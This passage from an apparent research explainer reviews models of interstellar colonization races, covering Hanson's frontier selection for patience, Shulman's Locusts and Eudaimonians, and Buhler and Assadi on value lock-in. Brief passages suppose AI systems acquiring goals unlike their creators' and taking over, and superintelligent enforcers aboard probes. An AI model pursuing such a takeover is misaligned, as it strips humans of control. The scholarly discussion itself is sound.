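| 50 | 9.0 | 110 light years | 172 | 0.64 of light speed |

The lineage that waits 40 years before launching probes spreads fastest. By the time it has travelled 10,000 light years, the lineage that waits 50 years is about 350 light years behind, and most of the good stars it reaches are already owned by others. The lineage that waits 30 years is even further behind, because it launches so few probes that it has to make short trips. Selection at the front therefore favours an intermediate wait over a shorter or longer one.

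At the front, only one probe from each colony should survive on average. If two survived, the lineage could give up the spare one to move faster, by launching a little earlier or aiming a little further. A lineage that averaged fewer than one would die out. Rapid growth around each star is therefore offset by heavy losses between stars, and the number of colonies in a leading lineage doesn't grow.

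Heavy losses make tough probes very valuable. Suppose a colony has to launch a trillion ordinary probes for one to survive. If it could halve the rate at which they fail, it would need only a million, and if it halved the rate again, it would need only a thousand. Frontier colonists would therefore pay up to a million times as much for a probe that was twice as tough.

### The speed of the wave

The fastest sustainable speed follows a simple equation:

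1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here w is the speed of the wave, v is the speed of a probe, g is the yearly growth rate of a colony's industry when it launches, and m is the share of probes lost per light year at the end of a flight. Speeds are fractions of light speed.

With a v of 0.9, a g of 5% and an m of 2%, the right-hand side is 1.11 + 0.4, or 1.51, so w is about 0.66. The wave takes 1.51 years to advance one light year. A probe flies that distance in 1.11 years, and growth at 5% takes the other 0.4 years to replace the 2% of probes lost on the way. The colony in the table reaches the 5% rate at year 40, as its growth slows from 10% to 2%, and 5% is also its average growth rate since landing.

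Faster growth or lower losses could speed up the wave more than better engines would. Probes travelling at 0.99 of light speed would raise the wave's speed only to 0.71 of light speed. With the original engines, growth of 50% a year would raise it to 0.87. Cutting losses to 0.2% per light year would have the same effect, because only the ratio of losses to growth matters. If growth were 1% a year, the wave would move at 0.32 of light speed.

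### Patience along the front

A colony that is ready to launch could wait a year and send 5% more probes, which would each arrive a year later. Launching now is the best choice only if a year's delay makes each probe worth 5% less to the colonists. They would wait too long if they minded delay less than this, and leave too early if they minded it more. The front therefore selects for colonists whose discount rate for delay at a fixed place equals the local growth rate, g.

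Delay matters to these colonists only because it leaves them further behind the front. The front reaches a star at distance D from home in year D/w, so a colony founded there in year t is t − D/w years late. Close to the front, its value is proportional to e^(−g(t − D/w)). The calendar date has no separate effect, so a colony founded a thousand years later but 660 light years further out is just as late and worth just as much. Hanson concludes that colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the front.

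Suppose we offer a colony at the front 100 probes now or 700 probes at the same star in forty years. It takes the 100, because at 5% a year it would need about 740 to make up for the delay. We then offer it 100 probes at the front now or 101 at the front in a million years, when the front will be about 660,000 light years further out. It chooses the 101.

These colonists have one consistent set of preferences, but researchers would find different discount rates depending on which rewards they asked about. If they asked only about rewards at one star, as experiments on language models cover only money paid to one user, they would find a discount rate of 5% and might conclude that the colonists cared about nothing beyond the next few centuries. If they asked only about descendants at the front, they would find no discounting. An exponential discounter with a rate of 5% everywhere would refuse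 the 101 probes, and a perfectly patient actor that wanted as many stars as possible would wait forty years for the 700.

Selection favours patience along the front because, on average, one probe from each leading colony survives to found a successor. A lineage at the front therefore doesn't multiply, so a descendant there in a thousand generations counts for as much as one in the next. This resembles Hansson and Stuart's conclusion that natural selection favours giving every generation equal weight.

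Colonists with these preferences would build little meant to last. A project that pays off at the same star after 100 years is worth less than 1% of one that pays off immediately. But they might invest in very long research projects, as Hanson suggests, although his model doesn't include new discoveries. Suppose a colony stays put for ten years and finds a better probe design. Light travels faster than the wave, so a radio message with the design would catch up with the front about twenty years later, and every leading colony could use the design from then on.

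Hanson treats colonists as indifferent to risk, which is reasonable when many probes fail independently of one another. That reasoning doesn't cover a danger that could hit the whole front at once, such as a collision with another civilization's wave, which he leaves out. Such a hazard would limit the colony's patience, as it would any other actor's. If the chance of an event that ended the expansion were one in a million each year, the wave would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, and the colony would want about 272 probes then in exchange for 100 now.

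### Falling behind

Even colonists with the best strategy sometimes fall behind through bad luck. If a probe lands late or a colony takes longer than usual to grow, its descendants find that others have taken the best stars. Hanson's model predicts that later generations will on average fall further behind. They stay longer at each star and launch more probes, which fly more slowly and less far. They also put more resources into finding out which stars are still free, and they settle for worse ones.

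Because these stragglers launch when growth is slower, they discount delay at a fixed place less steeply than the leaders, but they are still in a hurry. In the example, each light year further forward makes a colony worth about 7.6% more, and these gains compound. A straggler just behind the front would therefore rather take an even chance of gaining or losing ten light years on the wave than keep its position, because the gamble is worth about 30% more on average. Hanson expects colonists who have fallen behind to take long shots at getting back to the front.

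Colonists will also reject growth below some minimum rate. Suppose the best possible probes lose 1% of their number per light year. In a wave that moves at 0.66 of light speed, no colony should then tolerate growth of less than about 2% a year, even if its probes fly at nearly the speed of light. Colonists would leave behind any resource that supported only slower growth. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting its matter might take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson compares the result to a forest after a wildfire, with the kindling gone and the thick trunks barely touched.

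Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed through our region long ago and missed the Solar System. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each one's light. This fits his model, but it also fits a galaxy where nobody has ever colonized anything, and he acknowledges that this simpler explanation leaves no puzzles. If his model is right, a wall of fresh colonies should be visible somewhere, perhaps very far away.

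A second, slower wave could live on what the first one left, and its colonists could be more patient with slow projects. If their resources grew at 1% a year and they had the same probes as the first wave, they would advance at 0.32 of light speed and discount delay at a fixed place at only 1%. If both waves started from the same point at about the same time, the slower one would at any moment have reached only about 11% of the first wave's volume. Hanson calls these slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

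### When to leave the Solar System

Hanson's model predicts that a race for the stars would not begin with everybody launching as soon as they could. The colony in the first table does best to wait until its fastest growth is over. As long as its industry is growing faster than its average rate since landing, waiting another year raises that average, and with constant losses per light year, the highest average gives the fastest wave. Hanson proves that colonies launch only once their growth is slowing, both in this case and everywhere in a steady wave.

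The same logic could apply to the first departure. In his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson reviews how growth has sped up. Our distant ancestors' population doubled every quarter of a million years, farmers' numbers doubled every thousand years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. He thinks the next change could bring a doubling every two weeks. Colonists with the preferences the frontier will later favour would stay home while growth was still speeding up.

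Suppose that industry at home doubles every year and that a power discounts the value of reaching a given star at 5% a year. A probe launched now is worth about 1.28 probes launched in five years, but the factory capacity used to build it could instead grow enough in that time to build 32. Even a power intent on winning the race should therefore let that capacity grow at home and launch later.

Waiting for growth to slow might not take long. Going from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings, which would last about three decades at one doubling a year but only about 14 months at one every two weeks. Hanson's result therefore counts against a rush during the boom, but it is compatible with a great many launches soon afterwards.

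*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds a similar advantage in gathering resources first. It considers two groups that share one solar system's resources and want to reach stars 200 light years away. The first has 80% of the resources and launches immediately at 0.83 of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The second could reach only 0.55 of light speed and would arrive after 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive first, after 214 years. It must spend at least 7 years gathering but no more than 40, or the first group's lead becomes too great. The plan also fails if the second group takes too long to put the new resources to use.

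Sandberg points out that the first group made a mistake. With more resources, it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars and then launched for the distant ones. If both sides know each other's plans and have equally good technology, the richer side wins. A weaker power therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret, before its rival is ready, even if this wastes some of its growth.

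Colonists have less reason to wait if probes take few resources to build and launch. Hanson's colonists wait because more industry lets them launch more probes. But *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg) argues that a star-spanning civilization would find it relatively easy to launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. A power that can already send several probes to every star it wants gains little from having twice as many, so it might launch while its industry is still growing fast. Hanson warns that his model fits the later stages of colonization better than the start, when risk and changing technology matter more.

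### The colonists who stay behind

The 1998 model mostly describes colonists who are still trying to reach the front. Almost all of them should have left any region that the wave passed long ago. Hanson's 2008 chapter shows how a small exception could fill such regions with people or machines that have quite different preferences.

Suppose colonies sometimes leave a few settlers behind when they launch. The settlers give up on the race, develop whatever remains at their star and then send probes to deserted stars nearby. Even if this happens at only a few stars, their descendants could soon fill most of the region. Attackers from elsewhere can't profitably displace them, because Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer.

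The race selects against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly. In the earlier example, a lineage that left 0.1% of its industry at every star would advance about 0.013% more slowly than one that left nothing. When the faster lineage had crossed 100,000 light years, about the width of the Galaxy's disc, the slower one would be only 13 light years behind. That is much less than the 100 light years that each generation travels, and luck could easily make up for it.

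Small habits could then have large effects. Suppose two lineages are equally common at the front. One leaves settlers at one star in ten, perhaps because it keeps a crew to maintain its old launchers, and the other leaves them at one star in a thousand. The first would found about 99% of the lasting settlements. Its caretakers would end up controlling most of the settled stars, even though maintaining old launchers doesn't help anyone win the race.

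Hanson calls such habits somewhat arbitrary, since they persist in spite of selection at the front. In his theory, the race determines the time preference of the colonists at the front, but most of the volume inside an expanding sphere is far behind its edge, so we can infer very little about how patient the owners of most stars would be. The caretakers might plan for billions of years, or they might use up their star within a century. Competition between neighbouring settlements might eventually favour some kinds of settler, much as markets can favour savers, but the chapter doesn't model that.

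### Is there enough time for selection?

Selection needs many generations for new strategies to arise and spread. With trips of 100 light years, a wave would cross the Galaxy's disc in about a thousand generations, or about 150,000 years. A lineage 1% slower than the leaders would fall a whole trip behind after 10,000 light years, so selection would have plenty of time to weed out noticeably worse strategies.

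In Hanson's model, colonists stop often, so competition has many chances to reshape them. Sandberg objects that longer trips would leave fewer chances. With trips of 50,000 light years, the wave of colonists would cross the galactic disc in two generations. If the home civilization can send probes directly to distant galaxies, the first arrivals will carry whatever preferences their builders gave them. Hanson's chapter explicitly assumes that no probe can reliably and quickly travel a million light years in a single voyage, and that the fastest way to go very far is to stop frequently. Whether he is right depends on how often probes fail, which nobody knows.

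Repeated stops could still help a probe on a long journey. Sandberg reports that a probe launched towards distant galaxies at half the speed of light gradually loses speed as space expands, and that stopping every billion years to build up speed again would let it reach 86% further. But stops a billion years apart would allow very few generations for selection to act on.

A lack of generations would matter less if a few of the first colonists already wanted to win at any cost. They could calculate the best strategy in advance instead of waiting for chance variations to reveal it, so they would start ahead. Hanson thinks that enough such colonists, or one or two of them with more generations, could make his model accurate near the front. Exact copying, which AI systems might use, would preserve a winning strategy but remove the accidental changes that might produce a better one, so variety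 among the first fleets would matter even more.

The steady wave is an idealization too. Between galaxies, probes must travel much further to find useful material. Hanson expects colonists who foresee the gap to prepare by staying longer at the last stars and launching slower probes. They would look more patient at the edge of a galaxy than in the middle, even though their underlying preferences had not changed.

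### Could anyone prevent the race?

A government that controlled the launch sites could stop the selection before it started. Hanson's chapter describes a scenario in which a strong central authority gives every colonist nearly the same personality and preserves it for a million years. If those colonists preferred slow expansion, expansion would be slow. The authority would have to act early, while fast growth or innovation at home still lets it send richer and better-equipped fleets to overtake anyone who disobeys. Once growth at home slows, a group that flees fast enough will be out of reach.

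Control therefore begins to fail at the same slowdown that makes launching worthwhile in Hanson's model. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) find in *Outrunning the law* that a group trying to escape from a stronger one has two likely options, which are to flee at a significant fraction of light speed or to expand in every direction and claim as many resources as possible. Either could start the kind of race that Hanson describes.

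One power might also gain a permanent lead in the Solar System before anybody leaves it. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the decisive step would likely be starting to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The reader thought this was probably only 10 to 35 years away, unless advanced AI determined the winner first. A single winner could expand at whatever pace it liked, but it would still have to keep its colonies from diverging and later competing with one another.

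In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a future world government may be tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond the limits it can manage. It could not easily govern colonies light years away, and independent colonies could undo its rules on population, competition and changing values. The ban would fail if even one group escaped and kept expanding. One commenter noted that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape forever.

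Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent AI system that stays more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. The AI would enforce a short universal code and let no further probes leave without a copy of itself. The code could include rules against racing, which would prevent a lineage from launching earlier or spending more on speed. Forethought also suggests delaying expansion until technology is close to its limits, to give people time to choose the code and find out what dangers it must cover.

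If this worked, the colonists' time preferences would no longer decide how fast the frontier moved, so an impatient colony could not outrun a patient one. But the designers would be fixing policy for the distant future, and a bad code could last as long as the colonies. Identical enforcers could all share a fatal bug. Varied designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and one faulty enforcer could release a fast-expanding lineage. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task.

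Smaller agreements might relieve some of the pressure. In a March 1998 email exchange with Hanson about his paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether speed would matter only at the borders between coordinated regions, so that each region could concentrate its resources there and leave its interior fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that an interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it to find out. Ten years later, his chapter described "threads" of cooperating colonies that follow one path outwards, exclude outsiders and avoid sending two probes to the same star. Threads that cooperated well would gradually take up more of the front, so the race could select for cooperation within threads even while threads competed with one another.

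### New technology and the defence of stars

The model also applies only if technology has stopped improving. A lineage at the front has an advantage only if nobody behind it can build much faster probes. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for about a year's delay. While engines are still improving, the best position might therefore be at home, near the laboratories, and selection would favour colonists who could wait for the next design.

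Hanson's argument would apply more strongly once the best designs are known. He finds it plausible that technology will eventually stop improving, because physics sets limits and inventors will have searched most of the useful designs. His chapter assumes that this happens within a million years. He estimated at least a 5% chance that the chapter's assumptions, taken together, would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He did not estimate how patient the rest would be.

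The assumption that the first arrival keeps the star is just as important. Sandberg supports it by arguing that settlers who can turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy their own resources if invaded. The invader would then use resources on the attack and gain nothing. The threat would not deter an attacker who only wanted the settlers gone.

If conquest took few resources, a fleet that arrived a century late could still take the star, and each year of delay would reduce its value by much less than 5%. Colonists who spent longer building up their forces would then do better than they do in Hanson's model, and selection would favour more patience about delay at a fixed place. Long-range weapons that could destroy a colony but not capture it might have the opposite effect. A settlement at a star is easier to hit than a probe in flight, which can change course unpredictably, so the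 danger would give every colony another reason to launch early and leave nobody behind.

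## Would expansion favour actors who value nothing but expansion?

A long race to settle space could change what colonists want as well as how they value delay. In *What values will control the Future?*, a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buhler (2023) argues that some values lead their holders to expand more than others do, so the actors who end up with the most space should tend to hold those values. Someone who wants to spread for its own sake will probably settle more stars than someone who sees settlement as a kind of pollution. Buhler thinks the general claim is almost trivially true but is very unsure how large the effect would be.

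In the extreme case, an actor values nothing but expansion and uses every star it reaches only to make more probes. In 2012 Carl Shulman called such actors Locusts and compared them with Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy and interesting lives. If the Locusts always won, almost nobody would use the stars for anything worthwhile.

### Selection within and between civilizations

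Buhler distinguishes competition within a civilization from competition between civilizations. Within a civilization, the factions whose values best suit survival, copying and expansion come to control more of its resources. Between civilizations, those that expand most get the most territory. He expects selection within a civilization, if nothing stops it, to be much stronger than selection between civilizations, because it has far more opportunity to occur.

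Suppose eager expanders hold 10% of a civilization's territory and more careful settlers hold the rest. If the eager group's holdings grow by 1% more than the careful group's in each round of settlement, the eager group will hold 10.2% of the territory after two rounds and more than 99.9% after a thousand.

Early value lock-in would prevent expansion from favouring actors who value only expansion within a civilization. If a civilization fixed its values before it expanded and every colony kept them, a faster colony would not spread any new values. Selection could then act only on differences between civilizations.

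AI could make lock-in practical. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems have no natural lifespan, could store complicated goals without losing detail, and might be reset if their goals drifted. A civilization that relied on them to make its decisions and enforce its laws might keep the same values indefinitely.

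Lock-in has to come early, because late lock-in would only preserve the values that competition had already produced. Assadi compares this kind of unchosen change to the spread of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Almost nobody would have chosen that outcome, but no one could prevent it.

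Even a civilization with fixed values may have to compete with others. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. The researcher Maxime Riché estimates, on one set of assumptions, that if humanity never expanded, other civilizations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources it would have claimed. If so, selection between civilizations could affect most of the space we might settle.

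### The cost of worrying about suffering

Buhler also argues that expansion would select against concern for suffering. He imagines two groups that both value pleasure, only one of which also minds suffering. Suppose the group that minds suffering expects unrestrained expansion to cause 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of good, and weighs a unit of each equally. It still thinks expansion is worthwhile, but it has a reason to spend time and resources reducing the suffering, while the other group can leave without doing so.

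Disliking something does not always slow an actor down this much. In one of Buhler's examples, someone who values buildings and dislikes trees has less to fear, because expansion is unlikely to create trees by accident. Suffering, however, could arise in several ways. Punishing AI workers for mistakes may be a useful way to train them, and a small error in a plan to create happy minds might produce miserable ones. Sadistic or vengeful people might also gain control of the technology.

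Buhler argues that the group worried about suffering cannot leave all its precautions until after it has expanded. The work of settlement might involve minds that suffer, and before the group meets its rivals, it needs to plan how to avoid a terrible war. If someone corrupts the probes' goals after launch, it may be too late to fix them. He adds that people who worry about suffering are often sceptical of settling space at all. They could join their rivals' project and push for more care, but he expects the project to drive out anyone who slowed it down.

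### Shulman's case for a nearly even race

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts. They could expand at close to full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

Instructions about what to do after colonization would add almost nothing to the mass of a self-replicating probe. The probe already needs AI software, star maps and a huge library of engineering knowledge. The instructions might increase this data by a billionth, and the data would account for only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman supposes that the extra load slows the Eudaimonians' probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travel ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians fall a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four light days. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far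 more than this delay.

Even this disadvantage would eventually be decisive if the race could continue for ever, but the reachable universe is too small for that to happen. Suppose the two civilizations start ten light years apart. At a loss of one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would have to travel ten trillion light years to fall ten light years behind. The reachable universe extends less than 17 billion light years in any direction.

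Shulman also argued that probes could protect their goals from the kind of copying errors that change living things. A computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any differences. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point in the instructions, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Probes could therefore preserve a goal for billions of years without acting on it. Comparing copies would not help if an enemy rewrote all of them or if the designers had described the goal badly.

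His remaining reason is that wasteful ways of going faster stop being worthwhile as unclaimed space runs out. The Locusts might dismantle solar systems for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting a probe to the frontier. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would also burn resources if the extra speed won them enough new territory. Once they reached the last stars, more speed would gain them nothing. About half of a sphere's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so a civilization expanding through evenly spread stars would reach about half of them in the last fifth of its journey. From then on, fewer stars would remain unclaimed than it already held, and burning a star for speed would rarely be worthwhile.

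However, the Eudaimonians could keep their share of space and still burn many of the resources they passed while expanding. Two actors that wanted stars for different purposes could both benefit from agreeing to slow down. Locusts would have no reason to agree, because they have no use for the stars beyond expansion. Forethought says the likely scale of the waste is unclear.

### What a late start costs

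Shulman calculated the loss from carrying extra instructions, but much of the loss that worries Buhler comes from time spent preparing. A fleet that travels at nearly light speed and leaves a year late is a light year behind, a hundred times the loss in Shulman's example. How much this matters depends on how far away its rivals are.

Suppose two civilizations D light years apart expand in every direction at nearly the speed of light, and one starts T years after the other. If we ignore the expansion of space, the late starter reaches a galaxy first if the galaxy is more than T light years closer to it than to its rival. For very distant galaxies, this holds across a fraction (1 − T/D)/2 of the sky.

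| Distance between the civilizations | Late starter's share after a one-year delay | After a 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 45% | None, because its rival arrives before it launches |
| 100,000 light years | 49.9995% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion light years | Almost exactly 50% | 49.99995% |

A civilization therefore loses very little by being cautious in a race against distant civilizations, even if caution takes a thousand years. In a race between two factions in the same solar system, a short delay might give the faster faction nearly everything, if its probes could quickly fortify the stars they reached. So Buhler's argument about suffering is much stronger for selection within a civilization than between civilizations. A civilization that settled its disputes before launch could be careful without losing much.

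Some caution may even help a civilization expand. One of Buhler's readers brought up the physicist David Deutsch's view that a society needs tolerance and openness to criticism to keep creating knowledge. On this view, a society of single-minded expanders might stop correcting its mistakes. This would matter more while technology was still improving than once probes carried finished designs.

### Patience as a competitive advantage

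Hanson replied to Shulman that the Eudaimonians' strategy could work if they were patient. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star only after it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

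An actor would need to be extremely patient to wait until the end of the race. If it discounted at one part in a billion a year, it would value happy lives ten billion years from now only about 0.005% as much as the same lives today. It would therefore want to create some happy lives much earlier, which would take resources away from expansion. In the earlier example based on Hanson's model, a lineage that left 0.1% of its industry at every star advanced about 0.013% more slowly. Over ten billion light years, it would fall 1.3 million light years behind, more than a hundred million times as far as in Shulman's example.

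Paul Christiano makes a more general case for patience in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that evolution has favoured selfish drives largely because animals do not plan backwards from distant goals. An animal that simply wants food and offspring does not have to work out why it needs them. Similarly, a human organization that values growth for its own sake grows easily, but one that wants growth for another purpose struggles to expand without compromising that purpose. Organizations' values also drift as new staff join.

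Systems that could plan well and pass on exact copies of their goals would avoid both problems. A system whose goal was to fill the universe with happy people would put as much effort into gathering resources as one whose goal was to fill it with copies of itself. Christiano concludes, "What natural selection selects for is patience."

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, agrees that this could help some altruists survive but expects them to remain a minority. Companies, armies and rich families also plan strategically, and he doubts that caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future as much as any altruist. This objection seems right, because selection that favours only patience gives kindness no advantage over selfishness. The final mix would then depend heavily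 on which patient actors were there at the start.

A reader of Christiano's essay raised the further problem that even if people manage to build planners with stable goals, these may be less efficient than AI systems with messier designs and could lose to them long before anyone settles space. Christiano thought people would probably handle the transition, but put the chance at less than 90%.

### When selection has little to work on

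Another reader told Buhler that selection for expansionist values needs many varied competitors over a long period, with the winners gaining influence each time. This reader thought the people now trying to control advanced AI were more grasping than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that the relevant competition had hardly started, since nobody was yet racing to settle space.

Hanson's model of the frontier also depends on variety among the colonists. Shulman's probes would have very stable goals, but they would vary little if one or two powers built them all.

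AI systems on Earth could vary much more. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge considers "AI polytheism", a world in which many AI systems, perhaps trillions, compete economically or militarily. Software can be copied and replaced quickly, so selection could act over many generations before the first probe left.

High speeds would also weaken selection between civilizations. If even mildly expansionist civilizations can travel at nearly the speed of light, very keen ones cannot go much faster. Suppose a keen civilization expands at 99.9% of light speed and a reluctant one at 99%. If they start at the same time, the keen one will have covered 50.2% of the distance between them when they meet. But similar speeds help reluctant civilizations only if they decide to expand, and do not make up for a long delay when rivals are close.

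Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If settled regions were easy to defend, their owners could live by values that would lose in open competition. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have the ships to reach them.

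A group could therefore compete hard at first and turn to its own values once its territory was safe. Assadi traces this idea to Shulman. The strategy may still require patience, because the group might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. Good defences protect only what a group already holds. Forethought warns that people could still race to claim everything else, even if no one could conquer a neighbour.

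Assadi estimates the risk that competition will decide the future by multiplying the chances that each of the three protections will be absent. For example, if there is a 50% chance of having no world government, and a 50% chance that each of the other protections will be absent if the previous ones are, the risk is at least 12.5%. It could be higher because, for example, a world government might exist but fail to control competition.

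### Filters before launch

Much of the selection could happen before anyone leaves their home planet. In a 2025 review, Riché describes a series of contests in which the winners take most of the rewards. Forms of life, planets, species, regions, states and companies compete in turn, and finally individuals compete to influence the first superintelligent AI systems. He guesses that on Earth the people with the most influence over later expansion might number between ten and 10,000.

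These people would be far from typical. Riché expects the leading companies to value science, rapid technical progress and precise measurements of performance. The companies' culture could shape the goals of the first probes, even if nobody had chosen those goals for expansion into space. The winners might also be impatient, since success in a technology race is weak evidence of how much someone values the distant future.

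Other filters favour patience and restraint. Civilizations that cooperate badly and fight often are more likely to destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons. Those that care little about future generations are more likely to wreck their climate. A reckless civilization might expand quickly, but it would be less likely to survive long enough to start expanding.

Riché thinks these dangers are probably a much weaker filter than the contests, and he calls many of the proposed mechanisms speculative. He also gives the case for expecting different civilizations to have similar values without reviewing the arguments against it. One counterargument, from Will Aldred, is that AI systems could end up with goals very different from their creators'. If such systems took over, much of the earlier selection on their creators' values would no longer matter.

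### Which values would lose?

The outcome for each kind of actor depends on whether enthusiasm for expansion, patience or good defences matter most.

| | If enthusiasm matters most | If patient actors can postpone what they value | If settled regions are easy to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satiable** | Ends up with a tiny share | Still has a tiny share, unless it claims extra stars for protection | Keeps the little it wants |
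| **Impatient** | Loses ground by using stars early | Loses ground for the same reason | Can enjoy what it already holds |
| **Cautious** | Loses ground while it prepares | Loses little if its rivals are distant or its precautions can wait | Can take its time once its territory is safe |
| **Opposed to expansion** | Almost disappears from settled space | Loses too, because waiting does not make expansion acceptable | Can protect its home but cannot stop others from settling elsewhere |

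Hanson notes that an actor might be happy to lose the race for space if it thought winning required too much sacrifice. A satiable group that could defend its home would lose nothing it cared about if others took the rest of the Galaxy. Even with a safe home, though, a movement that thought nobody should settle other stars would lose almost everything it cared about. To prevent this, it would need to secure a ban before the first launch, or persuade its civilization to lock in a policy of staying home.

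Aldred suggested that some opponents of expansion might instead resort to destruction. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, a process called vacuum decay. The collapse would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger it, even a small group with few resources could end a race it could not win. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but if it were, patient expanders would have a strong reason to police everyone else, including satiable neighbours who posed no threat to their territory.
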